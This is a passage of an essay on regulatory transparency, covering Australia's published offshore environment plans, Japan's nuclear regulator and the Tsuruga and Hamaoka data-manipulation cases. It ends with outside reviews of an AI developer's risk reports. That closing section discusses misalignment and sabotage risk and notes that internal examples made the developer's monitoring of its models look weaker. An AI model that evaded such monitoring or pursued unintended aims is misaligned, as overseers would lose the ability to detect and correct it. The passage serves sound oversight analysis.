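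NOPSEMA supported the change and, according to its magazine *the Regulator* (2019), had been calling for new rules since 2015. It kept the documents confidential while asking for a law that would require their publication. A legal duty to publish would presumably protect it from complaints that it had broken a company's confidence.

The new rules applied to plans submitted from 25 April 2019 (NOPSEMA 2019). According to the Australian Government's *Explanatory Statement* (2019), NOPSEMA has five business days to check that a plan covers every required topic, without judging how well, and then publishes it. For most plans, a 30-day assessment period starts at once, though NOPSEMA can extend it.

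Plans for exploratory drilling and for seismic surveys, in which ships send pulses of sound into the seabed to map the rocks, are open to public comment for 30 days before NOPSEMA assesses them. NOPSEMA passes the comments to the company, which may change its plan and has up to 12 months to resubmit it with a statement responding to the comments in general terms. The assessment period starts when NOPSEMA receives the plan and the statement, and NOPSEMA must publish both within five business days. If the company later adds a new survey or well, the comment period starts again.

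When NOPSEMA accepts a plan, it publishes the final version and, if the public commented, a statement of how it took the comments into account. It was also meant to keep the earlier versions online so that readers could compare them. Plans for production wells have no comment period, because the public can comment earlier, on the proposal for the whole project.

The timing is better for commenters than in Britain's reactor design consultations, because they can write before the regulator's specialists have started their assessment. The Environment Agency consults on reactor designs after reaching preliminary conclusions.

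### What may go in the confidential part

Each environment plan has a "sensitive information part", which NOPSEMA reads but doesn't publish. It may contain:

- personal details in what people told the company or NOPSEMA;
- anything else those people asked to keep private, such as where a fishing boat makes its catch or why a place is sacred;
- the full text of replies from the relevant persons whom the company consulted.

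The list protects the people consulted and does not cover the company's own commercial secrets. Information about the work and its risks that comes from the company's contractors and sister companies must also be public, and the Australian Government wrote that it intended this. NOPSEMA checks the confidential part before publishing the plan, and sends the plan back if that part contains anything that does not belong there. US reactor licensing rules, by contrast, let a company ask to withhold its own secrets.

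A company can still keep a good deal private by leaving it out of the plan. Environment plans often refer to internal procedures and standards, and NOPSEMA told companies that they need not publish these as long as the plan describes their key features, such as the limits a procedure sets. For example, a plan might give the pressure above which the crew will stop drilling without explaining who has to watch the gauge or what happens if it fails.

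NOPSEMA does not publish the comments themselves, so outsiders can't easily check whether the company's general statement represents them fairly. The rules require NOPSEMA to explain how it used the comments only if it accepts the plan, so a commenter whose argument helped to defeat a plan might never learn that it did.

### Equinor's well in the Bight

The Norwegian company Equinor wanted to drill an exploration well called Stromlo-1 in the Bight, 372 kilometres from the coast and in about 2,240 metres of water. No one had drilled there before in water deeper than 1,316 metres. Equinor released a draft of its environment plan for comment on 19 February 2019. It submitted the plan two days before the new rules took effect but volunteered to follow them.

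The draft received more than 31,000 comments in 30 days, while Hitachi-GE's reactor design received 83 in three and a half years. But the total is a poor measure of how many different points people made. NOPSEMA treats thousands of identical comments as a single matter and can't consider "statements of fundamental opposition to oil and gas activity". Environmental groups were campaigning against the well, so a large share of the comments were probably either identical to others or statements of this kind.

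Equinor submitted a revised plan about a month after comments closed, with a statement of response. Finkel describes the consultation in some detail but gives no example of a change that a comment prompted. The regulator's objections had a more visible effect, as NOPSEMA sent the plan back for changes and did not accept it until December 2019, with conditions. Equinor dropped the project two months later, saying it was not commercially competitive.

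While NOPSEMA was still assessing the plan, two ministers asked Alan Finkel, Australia's Chief Scientist, to audit its assessment process. He had two months and the help of four experts. They interviewed NOPSEMA's staff, examined its procedures and met more than 70 people, including fishing associations, traditional owners and environmental groups. Finkel concluded that NOPSEMA was "a highly skilled, professional and competent regulator" with suitable procedures. Its environment division had about 25 specialists, many with doctorates, and computer records that prevented anyone from approving a plan without confirming that it met each legal test.

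These findings are reassuring about NOPSEMA's procedures but provide much less evidence about its judgement. The ministers had told Finkel not to consider the merits of its decisions or whether the law was adequate. He also reported before NOPSEMA had decided, so he could not compare its conclusions with the comments.

Finkel found three problems that matter for publication.

The first was NOPSEMA's side of the exchange. It had never published its requests to companies for further information. It had published a brief notice each time it sent a plan back, but it stopped when the new rules took effect. The public could now read a company's whole plan but had slightly less indication of what NOPSEMA thought of it. Finkel suggested that NOPSEMA publish more detail about both its requests and the plans it sent back.

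Another problem was the map of a possible oil spill. To find the area a blowout might affect, engineers simulate a spill many times, often more than 100, with different winds and currents, and map everywhere that at least one simulated spill reached. Some people thought the map showed a single spill, and Finkel considered their fears unwarranted. Their mistake supports the argument that published technical documents can mislead, but Finkel's remedy was for companies to publish more, including maps of individual spills.

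The third concerned who counted as a relevant person. Equinor consulted people with an interest in the area its planned work would affect, whose edge depended on how far underwater noise would travel, but not people with an interest only in the much larger area a blowout might reach. Some fishing associations, environmental groups and traditional owners objected to being left out. They could comment on the published draft, but a relevant person is entitled to enough information and time to work out how the project might affect them. Small groups told Finkel that they struggled to make sense of the plan in 30 days.

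### Workload, resubmissions and court cases since 2019

In 2019 NOPSEMA was receiving about 40 environment plans a year. It expected more that year, mainly because many existing plans were due for their five-yearly revision, so it is hard to tell how much work publication added. The completeness check and the comments take staff time, and assessment of a plan for exploration now starts at least 30 days later.

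Some assessments take far longer than the 30 days in the regulations. The list of released documents on NOPSEMA's *Freedom of Information* page gives a rough timeline of one, for a seismic survey called Regia. In June 2024 NOPSEMA told the survey company, CGG, that its plan was incomplete, and six days later that it was complete but would need more than 30 days. CGG resubmitted the plan that November and again in April 2025. NOPSEMA was writing up its decision on a fourth submission in February 2026, 20 months after the first letter. Most of this delay can't be due to publication. The document titles suggest repeated discussions about how to protect marine animals, and Finkel regarded several rounds of questions as normal under rules that set goals instead of detailed requirements.

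Publishing the plans has not ended requests for documents either. In early 2026 NOPSEMA released 31 more documents about Regia on request, including its assessment report and findings. It had previously released its findings on several other plans in the same way. In Australia, then, the public can read the company's plan but usually has to request the regulator's reasons for accepting it. This is almost the reverse of ONR's practice, which is to publish a summary of its decision but not the company's safety case.

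Requests for documents can take a long time. One applicant asked for the notices that NOPSEMA had issued between July and September 2024 about exploration drilling in the Otway basin, off Australia's south-east coast. NOPSEMA's entry for the request shows that it released a redacted letter to the company, ConocoPhillips, in August 2025. The entry also directs readers to ConocoPhillips's website, where the company had published a letter of this kind and its own responses. If the company is willing to publish such a letter, NOPSEMA has little reason to withhold it.

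The most serious consequences for companies came from the courts. In 2022 Dennis Tipakalippa, an elder from the Tiwi Islands, challenged NOPSEMA's acceptance of a plan by the Australian company Santos to drill gas wells in the Timor Sea. Santos had not consulted his clan, and the Federal Court set the acceptance aside that September. Santos had already started drilling, and it lost its appeal in December. In 2023 the same court overturned NOPSEMA's acceptance of a plan for a seismic survey by Woodside, another Australian company. NOPSEMA had accepted the plan on condition that Woodside consult further, but the judge ruled that NOPSEMA had to be satisfied about consultation before accepting it.

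Both cases depended on the older duty to consult relevant persons, which the 2019 amendments did not change, so opponents of publication can't fairly blame it for the rulings. Publication probably made such cases easier to prepare, since a published plan shows whom the company consulted and why it left others out. Requests for documents may also have helped. In June 2022 NOPSEMA released its findings on the Santos plan and a redacted version of the company's "Sensitive Stakeholder Information Report", apparently the confidential part of the plan.

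The Santos wells were for production, so the plan for them had no 30-day comment period. If it had, Tipakalippa's clan might have been able to object before NOPSEMA accepted the plan and the rig arrived, which would have cost Santos much less than the late objection did.

### Testing the reasons for keeping safety cases private

The usual reasons given for keeping safety cases secret are security, commercial confidentiality and frankness. The public environment plans are a useful test of these reasons, because they describe wells and serious accidents at the same kinds of site.

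Security is the strongest reason for withholding parts of a safety case. A saboteur can learn from an environment plan where the well is, what a blowout would do and how the company would respond. A safety case can add where the control room is, which valves and fire pumps the crew depend on, and what would happen if they failed. That justifies removing layouts and some of the fault analysis, but not the list of main hazards, the company's ranking of them or its arrangements for managing fatigue. In late 2024 NOPSEMA released two sections of the safety case for a drilling rig, the Ocean Onyx, to someone who had asked about its health and safety management. It removed some exempt information but evidently thought the rest was safe to publish.

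NOPSEMA has been even more open about a real accident. In December 2021 a fire cut the power on Prelude, Shell's floating gas plant. NOPSEMA finished its investigation report that month and released it on request two months later. It recorded deleting only irrelevant material, and nothing on security or commercial grounds. An account of how a plant failed is likely to be at least as revealing as many pages of its safety case.

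The commercial argument for keeping safety cases private is weaker. Environment plans are published with no exemption for the company's own secrets, and companies have kept submitting plans. The most valuable information about an exploration well is probably the geologists' forecast of what lies below, including pressures and temperatures, which belongs in the well operations management plan rather than the safety case. A safety case might contain a rig owner's own methods or a supplier's test data, but the regulator could redact these.

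NOPSEMA argued in 2019 that "solutions to safety issues should not be considered a competitive advantage". It described an operator that found faults in imported electrical equipment for areas where gas might be present. The equipment let in water in some weather. Two other operators in Australia had similar trouble with imported equipment. NOPSEMA found little sign that the three had discussed the problem, and each dealt with it differently, with varying success. When NOPSEMA asked another operator how it shared safety lessons, the company replied that staff took their experience with them when they changed jobs.

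This real case resembles the invented one of the standby pumps, except that the engineers who could have helped worked in the same industry and even the same region. Publishing safety cases might not have been enough, since a safety case describes how equipment should perform and may not mention that a delivery was faulty. Published inspection findings or revisions would have been more likely to reveal the fault. Still, the example shows that secrecy can reduce safety as well as public trust.

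There is less evidence on whether publication makes companies more guarded. If it does, the rules for environment plans show how they could lawfully hold back, by moving awkward detail into internal procedures. NOPSEMA published summaries of environment plans before April 2019 and has published successive versions of the plans since, so a researcher could look for signs that they became vaguer after that date. Companies already write safety cases for readers outside management, because workers' representatives have a right to information about the risks they face.

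### What Australia's safety review proposed

The government could have considered publishing safety cases when it reviewed offshore safety law. It began consulting on the review in June 2019, less than two months after the rules on environment plans took effect. The draft proposals, in the Department of Industry, Science, Energy and Resources' *Offshore Oil and Gas Safety Review* (2020), have 24 numbered headings, on matters from diving to mental health, but none concerns releasing safety cases to the public.

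The department proposed that everyone working on a rig or platform should be able to read its safety case at any time, without restriction. Each group of offshore workers can choose a health and safety representative, who has a legal power to obtain information about risks to the group, but in practice access depended on the operator. Representatives told a Senate inquiry in 2018 and a forum in 2019 that some operators gave them reasonable access to the safety case. They alleged that others made them ask a manager for it or were slow to provide it.

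It also proposed letting representatives send NOPSEMA evidence that a safety case needed revising. NOPSEMA would have to consider the evidence and reply in writing. At the time, only the operator or NOPSEMA could start a revision.

Another finding suggests why this might help. The Department of Industry, Science, Energy and Resources knew of many instances in which an operator lost safety-critical equipment or procedures and handled the loss as a routine internal change, when it should have submitted a revised safety case. NOPSEMA could then be relying on a description of safeguards that no longer existed. A member of the public who read the safety case would have the same outdated description, but a technician on the platform would know if, for example, a fire pump was out of service.

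### Britain's version of the same division

Britain also publishes environmental documents and keeps safety documents private, but it divides the work between two regulators. The Offshore Petroleum Regulator for Environment and Decommissioning, part of the energy department, handles environmental assessment. A company that wants to develop a sizeable new field must write an environmental statement, which goes online, and the public has at least 30 days to comment. Smaller projects often need no statement, so Britain publishes documents for fewer operations than Australia does.

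The Health and Safety Executive assesses the safety cases, jointly with the environmental regulator where a major accident could also cause serious pollution. A company must have its safety case accepted before it operates an installation, but neither regulator has to publish the case or its assessment. Outsiders can request them under information law. The Center for Progressive Reform did not want the United States to copy this system.

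Publishing environmental assessments has given British campaigners considerable influence over offshore approvals. In January 2025 a Scottish court quashed the approvals of two North Sea fields, Rosebank and Jackdaw, because their environmental assessments had left out the emissions from burning the oil and gas. The campaign groups Greenpeace and Uplift brought the case, and they could use published documents to check what the companies had omitted. If a safety case omitted something equally important, only the company, its workers and the regulators could notice.

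British workers' rights to see safety cases are largely a result of the Piper Alpha disaster. In July 1988 explosions and fire destroyed that North Sea platform and killed 167 people. The public inquiry concluded that the night shift had probably started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. It recommended that every installation have a safety case and that the workforce be more involved in safety. Elected safety representatives can now see the safety case and ask for a written summary of its main features. The company must consult them when it prepares or revises the case, and must explain in the case how it did so.

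### Can workers stand in for the public?

Workers are in some ways better readers of a safety case than the public would be. They can see the parts that a published version would have to leave out, and they can compare the document with the plant. Dallas warned nuclear inspectors that the two may not match. Workers are also the people most at risk in a fire. A representative who sees a mistake can raise it the same day, while a member of the public might find it years after the regulator had accepted the safety case.

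But offshore workers depend on the company for their jobs. The Department of Industry, Science, Energy and Resources included protection against discrimination and coercion in its review, and heard that some representatives had not been given time off for training. Crews on short contracts sometimes had no chance to choose a representative. A technician may know that a valve sticks but be unable to judge the calculation of how often it will fail. Representatives have no budget for an engineer who could judge it, a difficulty that objectors at Sizewell B also had.

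Workers cannot easily compare companies, either. A representative on one platform with the leaking electrical equipment could have read the platform's entire safety case without learning that two other operators had the same problem.

Giving workers access to the safety case also doesn't help people on shore. A blowout in the Bight could have damaged the livelihoods of fishery owners, and the chance of one would have depended largely on the equipment and training described in the unpublished documents. Workers who read the safety case still can't tell how thoroughly the regulator examined it without seeing the regulator's assessment, which neither country routinely publishes.

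Like the protective orders in US reactor licensing, workers' access lets a few people see nearly everything but not necessarily share it. This access is worth having even if the public can read nothing. NOPSEMA could also publish its own findings on each safety case, with sensitive details removed, at little risk. It already releases its findings on environment plans to people who ask, so its staff have practice in deciding what to remove.

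## Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority after Fukushima

Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) does much of its questioning of companies about safety in open meetings, whereas offshore regulators in Australia and Britain seldom let the public see theirs. The NRA has worked this way since it replaced the regulators in charge at the time of the Fukushima accident of March 2011, when an earthquake and tsunami cut off cooling to three reactors and their cores melted.

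In July 2012 an independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament called the Fukushima accident "manmade". It blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power. The main regulator relied on the utilities' expertise and belonged to the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. The commission found that the utilities had used their influence to delay or weaken new safety rules.

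Eight days later, the government office preparing the new regulator published its principles for openness. Japan's Cabinet Secretariat (2012), in *Approach to Information Disclosure by the Nuclear Regulation Authority*, wrote that the NRA would need transparency to earn trust at home and abroad. Openness was therefore mainly meant to correct overly close relations between the regulator and industry. The rules have been less useful for catching a company that falsified its calculations.

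### What the NRA has to publish

The NRA opened on 19 September 2012 with five commissioners, who take the decisions, and a secretariat that reviews applications and inspects plants. It adopted a transparency policy the same day (NRA, 2012). Under the policy, it publishes, without waiting for a request, as many regulatory documents as it can, except those exempt under the information disclosure law. It also puts its instructions to companies in writing, including any first given orally in an emergency.

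| Who meets | What the NRA publishes under its policy |
|---|---|
| The commissioners at a formal meeting, or an expert panel | The proceedings, minutes and papers |
| Three or more commissioners discussing regulation informally | The date, participants, a summary and papers |
| Commissioners or staff with a company | The date, participants, a summary and papers |
| Commissioners or staff with officials who promote nuclear power | The same, since January 2023 |
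| One or two commissioners with the NRA's own staff | Not on the policy's list |

The NRA also streams its public meetings, and the open sessions at which it reviews restart applications have full minutes.

The NRA has unusually detailed rules on private contacts with nuclear companies. Anyone from a nuclear company needs an appointment, and at least two NRA staff must attend the meeting except in an emergency. Courtesy calls are exempt, but under the NRA's policy as amended in 2023, any visit longer than five minutes counts as a regulatory discussion, whatever its subject. Staff may not hold what amounts to an unrecorded meeting by e-mail.

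The NRA aims to post records of these meetings, and companies' submissions, within a week. The 2012 policy required only that it post them promptly. Japanese readers can therefore follow a review about as closely as users of the American docket, and can also read what each side said at the meetings.

The NRA's disclosure policy gives four examples of information exempt from publication: material that foreign governments or international bodies want kept private, information about nuclear security and non-proliferation, trade secrets, and anything that would hamper inspections if it became public. During an inspection or investigation, the NRA need only publish a report of the important points, so it can investigate a company for months without telling the public.

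### The boxes in the published papers

Companies usually redact the papers they submit for review themselves, replacing each confidential passage with an empty box and a note that it contains a trade secret or concerns security. The NRA's reviewers see the full text and could presumably object to a redaction, but the transparency policy contains no procedure for checking redactions and does not require a sworn statement like the one American companies file.

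Readers who suspect that a redaction hides too much can request the document under the disclosure law. If the NRA refuses, they can appeal, and a review board can read the withheld text. The law also requires the NRA to release commercial information that people need to protect their lives or health. That might cover a bad failure record like the hypothetical pump maker's, but the requester would first have to suspect that the record was bad.

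The two worst failures in the NRA's reviews involved misleading entries in text and figures that the company at each plant had shown to the regulator, so masking does not explain these failures.

### Tsuruga 2: the borehole logs that changed

Japan Atomic Power applied in November 2015 to restart Tsuruga 2, a reactor on the Sea of Japan coast. Experts had suspected an active fault beneath the reactor building, and Japanese rules prohibit important reactor buildings over a fault that might move. The company drilled into the rock and recorded in borehole logs what geologists saw at each depth. Soft, "unconsolidated" material in a crushed zone suggests the fault moved fairly recently, while "consolidated" material suggests it has been still for much longer.

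At an open review meeting on 7 February 2020, the NRA's staff pointed out that more than ten log entries had changed without explanation since an earlier version. In one log, the company had changed its description of a clay-like band 1.5 centimetres wide from "unconsolidated", in November 2018, to "consolidated". It had replaced geologists' naked-eye observations with its own interpretation of thin slices of rock under a microscope. The microscopic interpretation may well have been more accurate, but readers could no longer see that the two methods disagreed or tell which one an entry came from.

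The company gave its explanation a week later at a half-hour meeting. According to the NRA's *Minutes of the 835th Review Meeting* (2020), a reviewer had since compared ten of the logs with their earlier versions and found that the company had also reversed the recorded direction of the fault's slip at a depth of 52.72 metres. The staff had not yet checked the other logs, which numbered more than 50. Another official said that listening to the company's explanation had been a waste of time.

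The commissioner in charge, Akira Ishiwatari, then presented the borehole logs for Tokai 2, another of the company's plants. They were copies of the contractors' originals, some handwritten and one dated 1958, with only people's names blacked out. The company had retyped every log for Tsuruga. Ishiwatari asked why, and the NRA demanded the originals and a history of every change.

The NRA's staff noticed the changes by comparing successive versions of Japan Atomic Power's papers. Publication seems to have played little part in the discovery. Any geologist could have made the same comparison, but there is no sign that anyone outside the NRA did so first. In its own *Root Cause Analysis* (2021), the company traced the first entries overwritten with microscope results to papers for an open meeting in December 2017. The NRA's reviewers also had those papers and took more than two years to object,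 so outsiders had plenty of time to notice the changes first.

This was partly because the company drew attention away from the logs. It presented the main paper at meetings and attached the logs as reference material. In November 2017 it gave the staff a list of changes but described them only as corrections to the wording. The analysis lists 47 shortcomings in the company's conduct. In 2019 one manager noticed that colleagues had overwritten entries but did not object, thinking the overwriting was technically sound.

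Openness mattered more after the staff objected, because it made it hard for either side to settle the matter quietly. Within days, Toyoshi Fuketa, then the NRA's chairman, told reporters that the rewriting was "pretty terrible", and the company had to defend it in a meeting with public minutes.

The NRA suspended its review meetings on Tsuruga 2 in August 2021. It wanted the company to show that it could trace each piece of data to its source and would explain its reasoning when different methods gave different results (NRA secretariat, *Inspection Results on the Rewriting of Tsuruga 2 Borehole Data*, 2022). The review resumed in October 2022. By then the secretariat had concluded that it could not confirm any intent to falsify data (Jiji Press, *Tsuruga Review to Resume*, 2022). The company had always denied any such intent.

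More errors led to a second halt. The NRA then reviewed an amended application that focused on one fault, known as K. *Outline of the Review Result for Tsuruga 2* (Nishimura, 2024) records that the public could send scientific and technical comments on the draft decision from 29 August to 27 September 2024. On 13 November the NRA refused the application, its first refusal under the post-Fukushima rules, because the company had not ruled out that the K fault was active and continued beneath the reactor building. The refusal was not a penalty for rewriting the logs, though the logs were part of the geological evidence.

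If the company had filed the contractors' original logs from the start, as it did for Tokai 2, anyone could have seen what it later changed. Confidentiality evidently did not prevent it from filing them, since almost nothing had to be removed from the Tokai 2 logs.

### Hamaoka: the earthquake waves

The manipulation at Hamaoka was harder to detect. The plant is on the Pacific coast, in an area where seismologists expect a very large earthquake, and its reactors have been shut since 2011. Its owner, Chubu Electric, applied in 2014 and 2015 to restart units 3 and 4. To do so, it had to estimate the strongest shaking an earthquake could cause at the site, which the reactors must be able to withstand.

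Nobody can predict exactly how the ground will shake, so engineers simulate it many times with slightly different assumptions. Chubu told the NRA that it had produced 20 sets of waves for each case and chosen the one closest to the average. Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026) reports that employees instead chose the wave they wanted first, then picked 19 others that made it look average.

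An invented example with one number per wave shows why this works. Suppose simulated waves have an average peak of 1,000 units, with a standard deviation of 100. An engineer who wants a lower figure runs 200 simulations, picks a wave that peaks at 900, and finds 19 others that bring the average of the set to 900. The paper for the review meeting shows the 20 waves and a representative one at their average, as required, but leaves out the other 180.

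Twenty honestly chosen waves would average 900 or less only about once in 250,000 attempts. But a reader who sees only those 20 can't know that the true average is 1,000.

In September 2026 a committee of outside lawyers reported that at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments involved false explanations, concealment or other misconduct. The committee could not judge the other 17 because too few records survived (Zhang, 2026, *Seismic Data Fraud at Japanese Nuclear Plant Rated "Most Serious"*). Employees had felt under pressure from senior management, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026).

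A whistleblower reported the manipulation to the NRA in February 2025 through a system set up under the reactor regulation law (Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric's Data Cherry-Picking Discovered via Whistleblowing*). By then the false figures had passed through years of public review. On 29 September 2023 the NRA had judged Chubu's estimate of the shaking to be broadly appropriate. A panel of outside experts advising the local government discussed the estimate in January 2024, according to Shizuoka Prefecture (2024), but the manipulation did not come to light.

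At Tsuruga, the NRA's staff had two conflicting versions of a log. Comparing Chubu's papers would have revealed nothing, because they were consistent with each other and described a sound method. The evidence was in simulations that Chubu had run but left out, so the open meetings only let more people examine the same incomplete set of waves.

Chubu's internal safeguards also failed. According to *Reading the Investigation Report on Hamaoka*, a software engineer's blog post (Wakasugi, 2026), neither the checks by experts from outside the responsible department nor the company's whistleblowing line worked. The causes the lawyers identified included features of the system that made cheating unlikely to be discovered. In January 2022, Chubu had given the NRA's staff a paper on how it checked the quality of its review documents, along with papers on the earthquake estimates, according to the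 NRA secretariat's hearing record for Hamaoka (2022).

Chubu announced its suspicions about the estimates on 5 January 2026, about 11 months after the whistleblower's report. The NRA had good reason to investigate quietly, since an early announcement might have exposed the whistleblower or prompted someone to destroy records. The reactors were not running, so the delay probably added little danger. But during those months, people near the plant did not know that the regulator had reason to doubt figures it had publicly accepted.

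### What the NRA has done about Hamaoka

On 7 January, after the matter became public, NRA chairman Shinsuke Yamanaka called it "a fabrication of screening data directly related to (nuclear plant) safety" and suspended the review (Jiji Press' *Japan NRA Blasts Chubu Electric over N-Plant Data Fraud*, 2026). He expected the review to start over and wanted the secretariat to investigate on site.

On 14 September Chubu said it would withdraw its applications and that its president and chairman would resign. It has since submitted an improvement plan. On 1 December Japanese media, citing unnamed sources, reported that the NRA's secretariat had given the case the most serious of its four ratings. As of early December, the NRA was expected to penalise Chubu before the end of the year.

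The NRA has been less willing to change how it checks calculations. In November, Kotaro Tatsumi, a Communist member of parliament, asked it to run its own analyses, and it declined, according to the party's newspaper (Shimbun Akahata's *NRA Should Do Its Own Analysis*, 2026). Repeating every company's work would be expensive, but checking a sample might be enough. In the invented example, a regulator that ran 20 simulations would get an average near 1,000. A gap of 100 between two honestly produced sets of simulations would occur by chance less than once in 500 comparisons.

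Three days after Chubu's announcement, the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, an anti-nuclear group, called for a comprehensive review of the NRA's past screening (CNIC, 2026). The case for a review is strong, because neither the NRA's questions nor its open meetings would have revealed the deception at Hamaoka if the whistleblower had kept quiet. That doesn't mean that other companies have deceived the NRA.

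The affair has also raised doubts about the NRA's own records. In December Tatsumi complained that the secretariat had used artificial intelligence to alter material on Hamaoka that it gave to a member of parliament. Such alteration is hard to defend when the NRA tells companies to preserve their original data. The secretariat apologised, according to Shimbun Akahata's *Official Documents Altered with AI* (2026).

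### Three meetings the public missed

In January 2013, within months of the NRA's creation, a senior official in its secretariat broke its transparency rules by meeting Japan Atomic Power's staff without a second NRA staff member present. The official gave them a draft of the expert panel's report on the faults at Tsuruga before the panel had discussed it in public. The NRA removed the official from the post, and on 6 February it extended the rules to cover talks about procedure as well as those about the substance of regulation (NRA, 2013).

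New research suggested that more volcanic ash could fall on Kansai Electric's plants than the company had allowed for, and the NRA had to decide how to respond. On 6 December 2018, commissioners Fuketa and Ishiwatari discussed the matter with staff in the chairman's office, and the NRA kept no minutes of the discussion. The commissioners dealt with the matter at a public meeting six days later.

The *Mainichi* newspaper revealed the private meeting in early 2020, and one of its reporters questioned Fuketa about it (NRA press conference record, February 2020). The reporter said staff had handed out a paper comparing two courses of action, and apparently a draft of the order that the NRA later approved in public. The draft was marked for disposal after the meeting. It described the plants as failing to meet the standards, while the public version described them only as possibly failing. The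 reporter had made a disclosure request for papers showing how the order was written, but the NRA had not released the draft.

Fuketa replied that he did not remember seeing the draft. He insisted that nobody had chosen between the options, because only the full commission has that authority. On his account, there was little to decide, since he had already told reporters roughly what the NRA would do and Kansai Electric had not yet agreed to recalculate the size of the eruption. He thought the disposal mark was a way of keeping early drafts from circulating, much like a version number.

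This is a reasonable defence of the outcome but a poor defence of keeping no minutes. When asked whether the NRA was really transparent, Fuketa said he thought so. He also accepted that amending a draft order at such a meeting should never happen, but without minutes nobody can show whether those present did so. The change in wording from failing to possibly failing could affect whether the plants were allowed to keep running.

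The NRA's policy did not require a record of the meeting, because it covered informal meetings only if three or more commissioners attended, and only two did. The current policy has the same threshold. Lowering it to two would cover such meetings, though staff could still brief the commissioners one at a time.

The third case became public in December 2022, when CNIC published details of a leaked document. The secretariat's staff had been meeting officials from the economy ministry's energy agency since the summer to discuss new rules for ageing reactors. The meetings began before the commissioners had asked staff to work on the subject, and the staff kept no minutes. Parliament had separated nuclear regulation from the economy ministry to prevent this kind of closeness, but the rules on contacts covered only contacts with companies.

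The NRA fixed that gap quickly. On 25 January 2023 it extended the rules to the parts of three government bodies that promote nuclear power, including the energy agency (NRA secretariat's *Amendment of the Transparency Policy*, 2023). The NRA dealt publicly with two of the three lapses only after a leak or a newspaper revealed them. Its published records could not have revealed the unrecorded meetings.

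### Do open meetings push the real discussion elsewhere?

Japan offers some support for critics of open regulation, who often argue that public meetings are a performance and matters are settled in private. Companies usually take their papers to staff hearings before presenting them at an open review meeting. The record of the Hamaoka hearing in January 2022 is numbered 115 and 148, apparently separate counts of hearings for the two reactors. Much of the detailed work must therefore happen in these hearings.

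Open meetings can also leave misunderstandings that neither side wants to clear up in public. Japan Atomic Power blamed part of its trouble at Tsuruga on an open meeting in October 2019, after which it misread what the NRA wanted. It concluded that it should have asked for a private meeting to check. By February 2023 it was asking for such meetings. The NRA secretariat's record of a meeting on Tsuruga 2 (2023) describes a session of about two hours to review comments from an open meeting ten days earlier.

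However, the talks that moved out of the main meeting into these two smaller sessions are still on the public record. The NRA posted the list of papers and an automatic transcript. The speakers do not check the transcripts, and the software makes some odd mistakes, but a patient reader can follow the discussion.

The open meetings on Tsuruga were a substantive part of the review. At them, a reviewer announced a new discrepancy, and Ishiwatari got the company to admit that it could supply older original logs. An official told the company's executives directly that their explanation was useless. The company had been taking its papers to private hearings for years, but those had not led to this confrontation.

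Some in the industry thought the early NRA talked to companies too little. In *On Accountability*, Hattori (2013), writing as president of the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade body, called for a franker exchange of views. He objected to the NRA's distance from others rather than to its openness, and pointed out that the American regulator held such discussions in public. He also complained that local governments were still waiting for the NRA's chairman to explain its decisions to them.

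An International Atomic Energy Agency team that reviewed the NRA in January 2016 was more favourable. It concluded that the NRA had shown independence and transparency but needed more technical expertise. This is useful evidence about the institution, but it does not show where the NRA's staff and the companies reach agreement.

The transcripts could help settle whether the open meetings are a formality. A researcher could take a sample of disputed points and compare what companies and reviewers said at the hearings with what they later said in public, much as scholars have done with other public bodies' deliberations. If their positions hardly changed, that would suggest the meetings are a formality. The method would not cover internal NRA discussions, like the one in 2018, because the NRA does not have to record them.

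## Published reviews of AI developers' risk reports

Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable ones, do not have to satisfy a regulator with a safety case before release. In China, which comes closest to requiring this, companies must register public chatbots and submit a security assessment before launch, but the process has mainly concerned prohibited content. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to restrict a model's sale under the EU's AI Act, but developers do not need its consent to launch one.

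Government testing is largely voluntary. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, declined to submit its latest model to a leading British institute for testing. The Trump administration has an AI security framework but had declined to publish it. Anthropic's draft of a federal AI bill leaked in October. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) reports that Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, objected that the bill seemed to set an enormously high bar for the government to block a model.

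The closest equivalent to a safety case in AI is a risk report, in which a developer argues with evidence that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Reviews by outsiders who have read the confidential version are the closest equivalent to a regulator's assessment report. METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026 and lists them on its web page *Updates*.

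### The October 2026 review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the models the company had on 15 July. In one section, Anthropic argued that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

METR responded on 20 October with *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

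METR accepted the risk report's conclusion but little of the argument for it. ONR took a similar view of EDF's ten-yearly review of Sizewell B, but ONR could tell EDF to resubmit the weak parts, while METR could only publish its opinion.

The reviewers read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which includes examples that the company left out of the public version. They wrote that these examples made Anthropic's monitoring of its models look weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would have been too optimistic about the monitoring and could not have known it.

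This kind of warning is useful but imprecise. Suppose a company reports publicly that its monitoring flagged 95 of 100 staged incidents, but discloses only in the internal version that it missed four real ones. If a reviewer may say only that the withheld examples were discouraging, readers learn that they should trust the monitoring less, but not how much less. Four misses in 60 real incidents would be only slightly worse than the test result, while four misses in five incidents would be alarming.

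METR disclosed the review's limits at the top. The review was "relatively lightweight" and relied solely on the internal report, so the reviewers did not check the data behind it. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues wrote that Anthropic's comments had led to minor changes but had not altered any conclusion. The veto still matters because readers can't tell how many reviews a company has blocked, though there is no sign that Anthropic has blocked any.

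### The missing figures in 2025

The first report in the series, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), considered whether Anthropic's models might act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. It put the risk at "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic released the report with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR.

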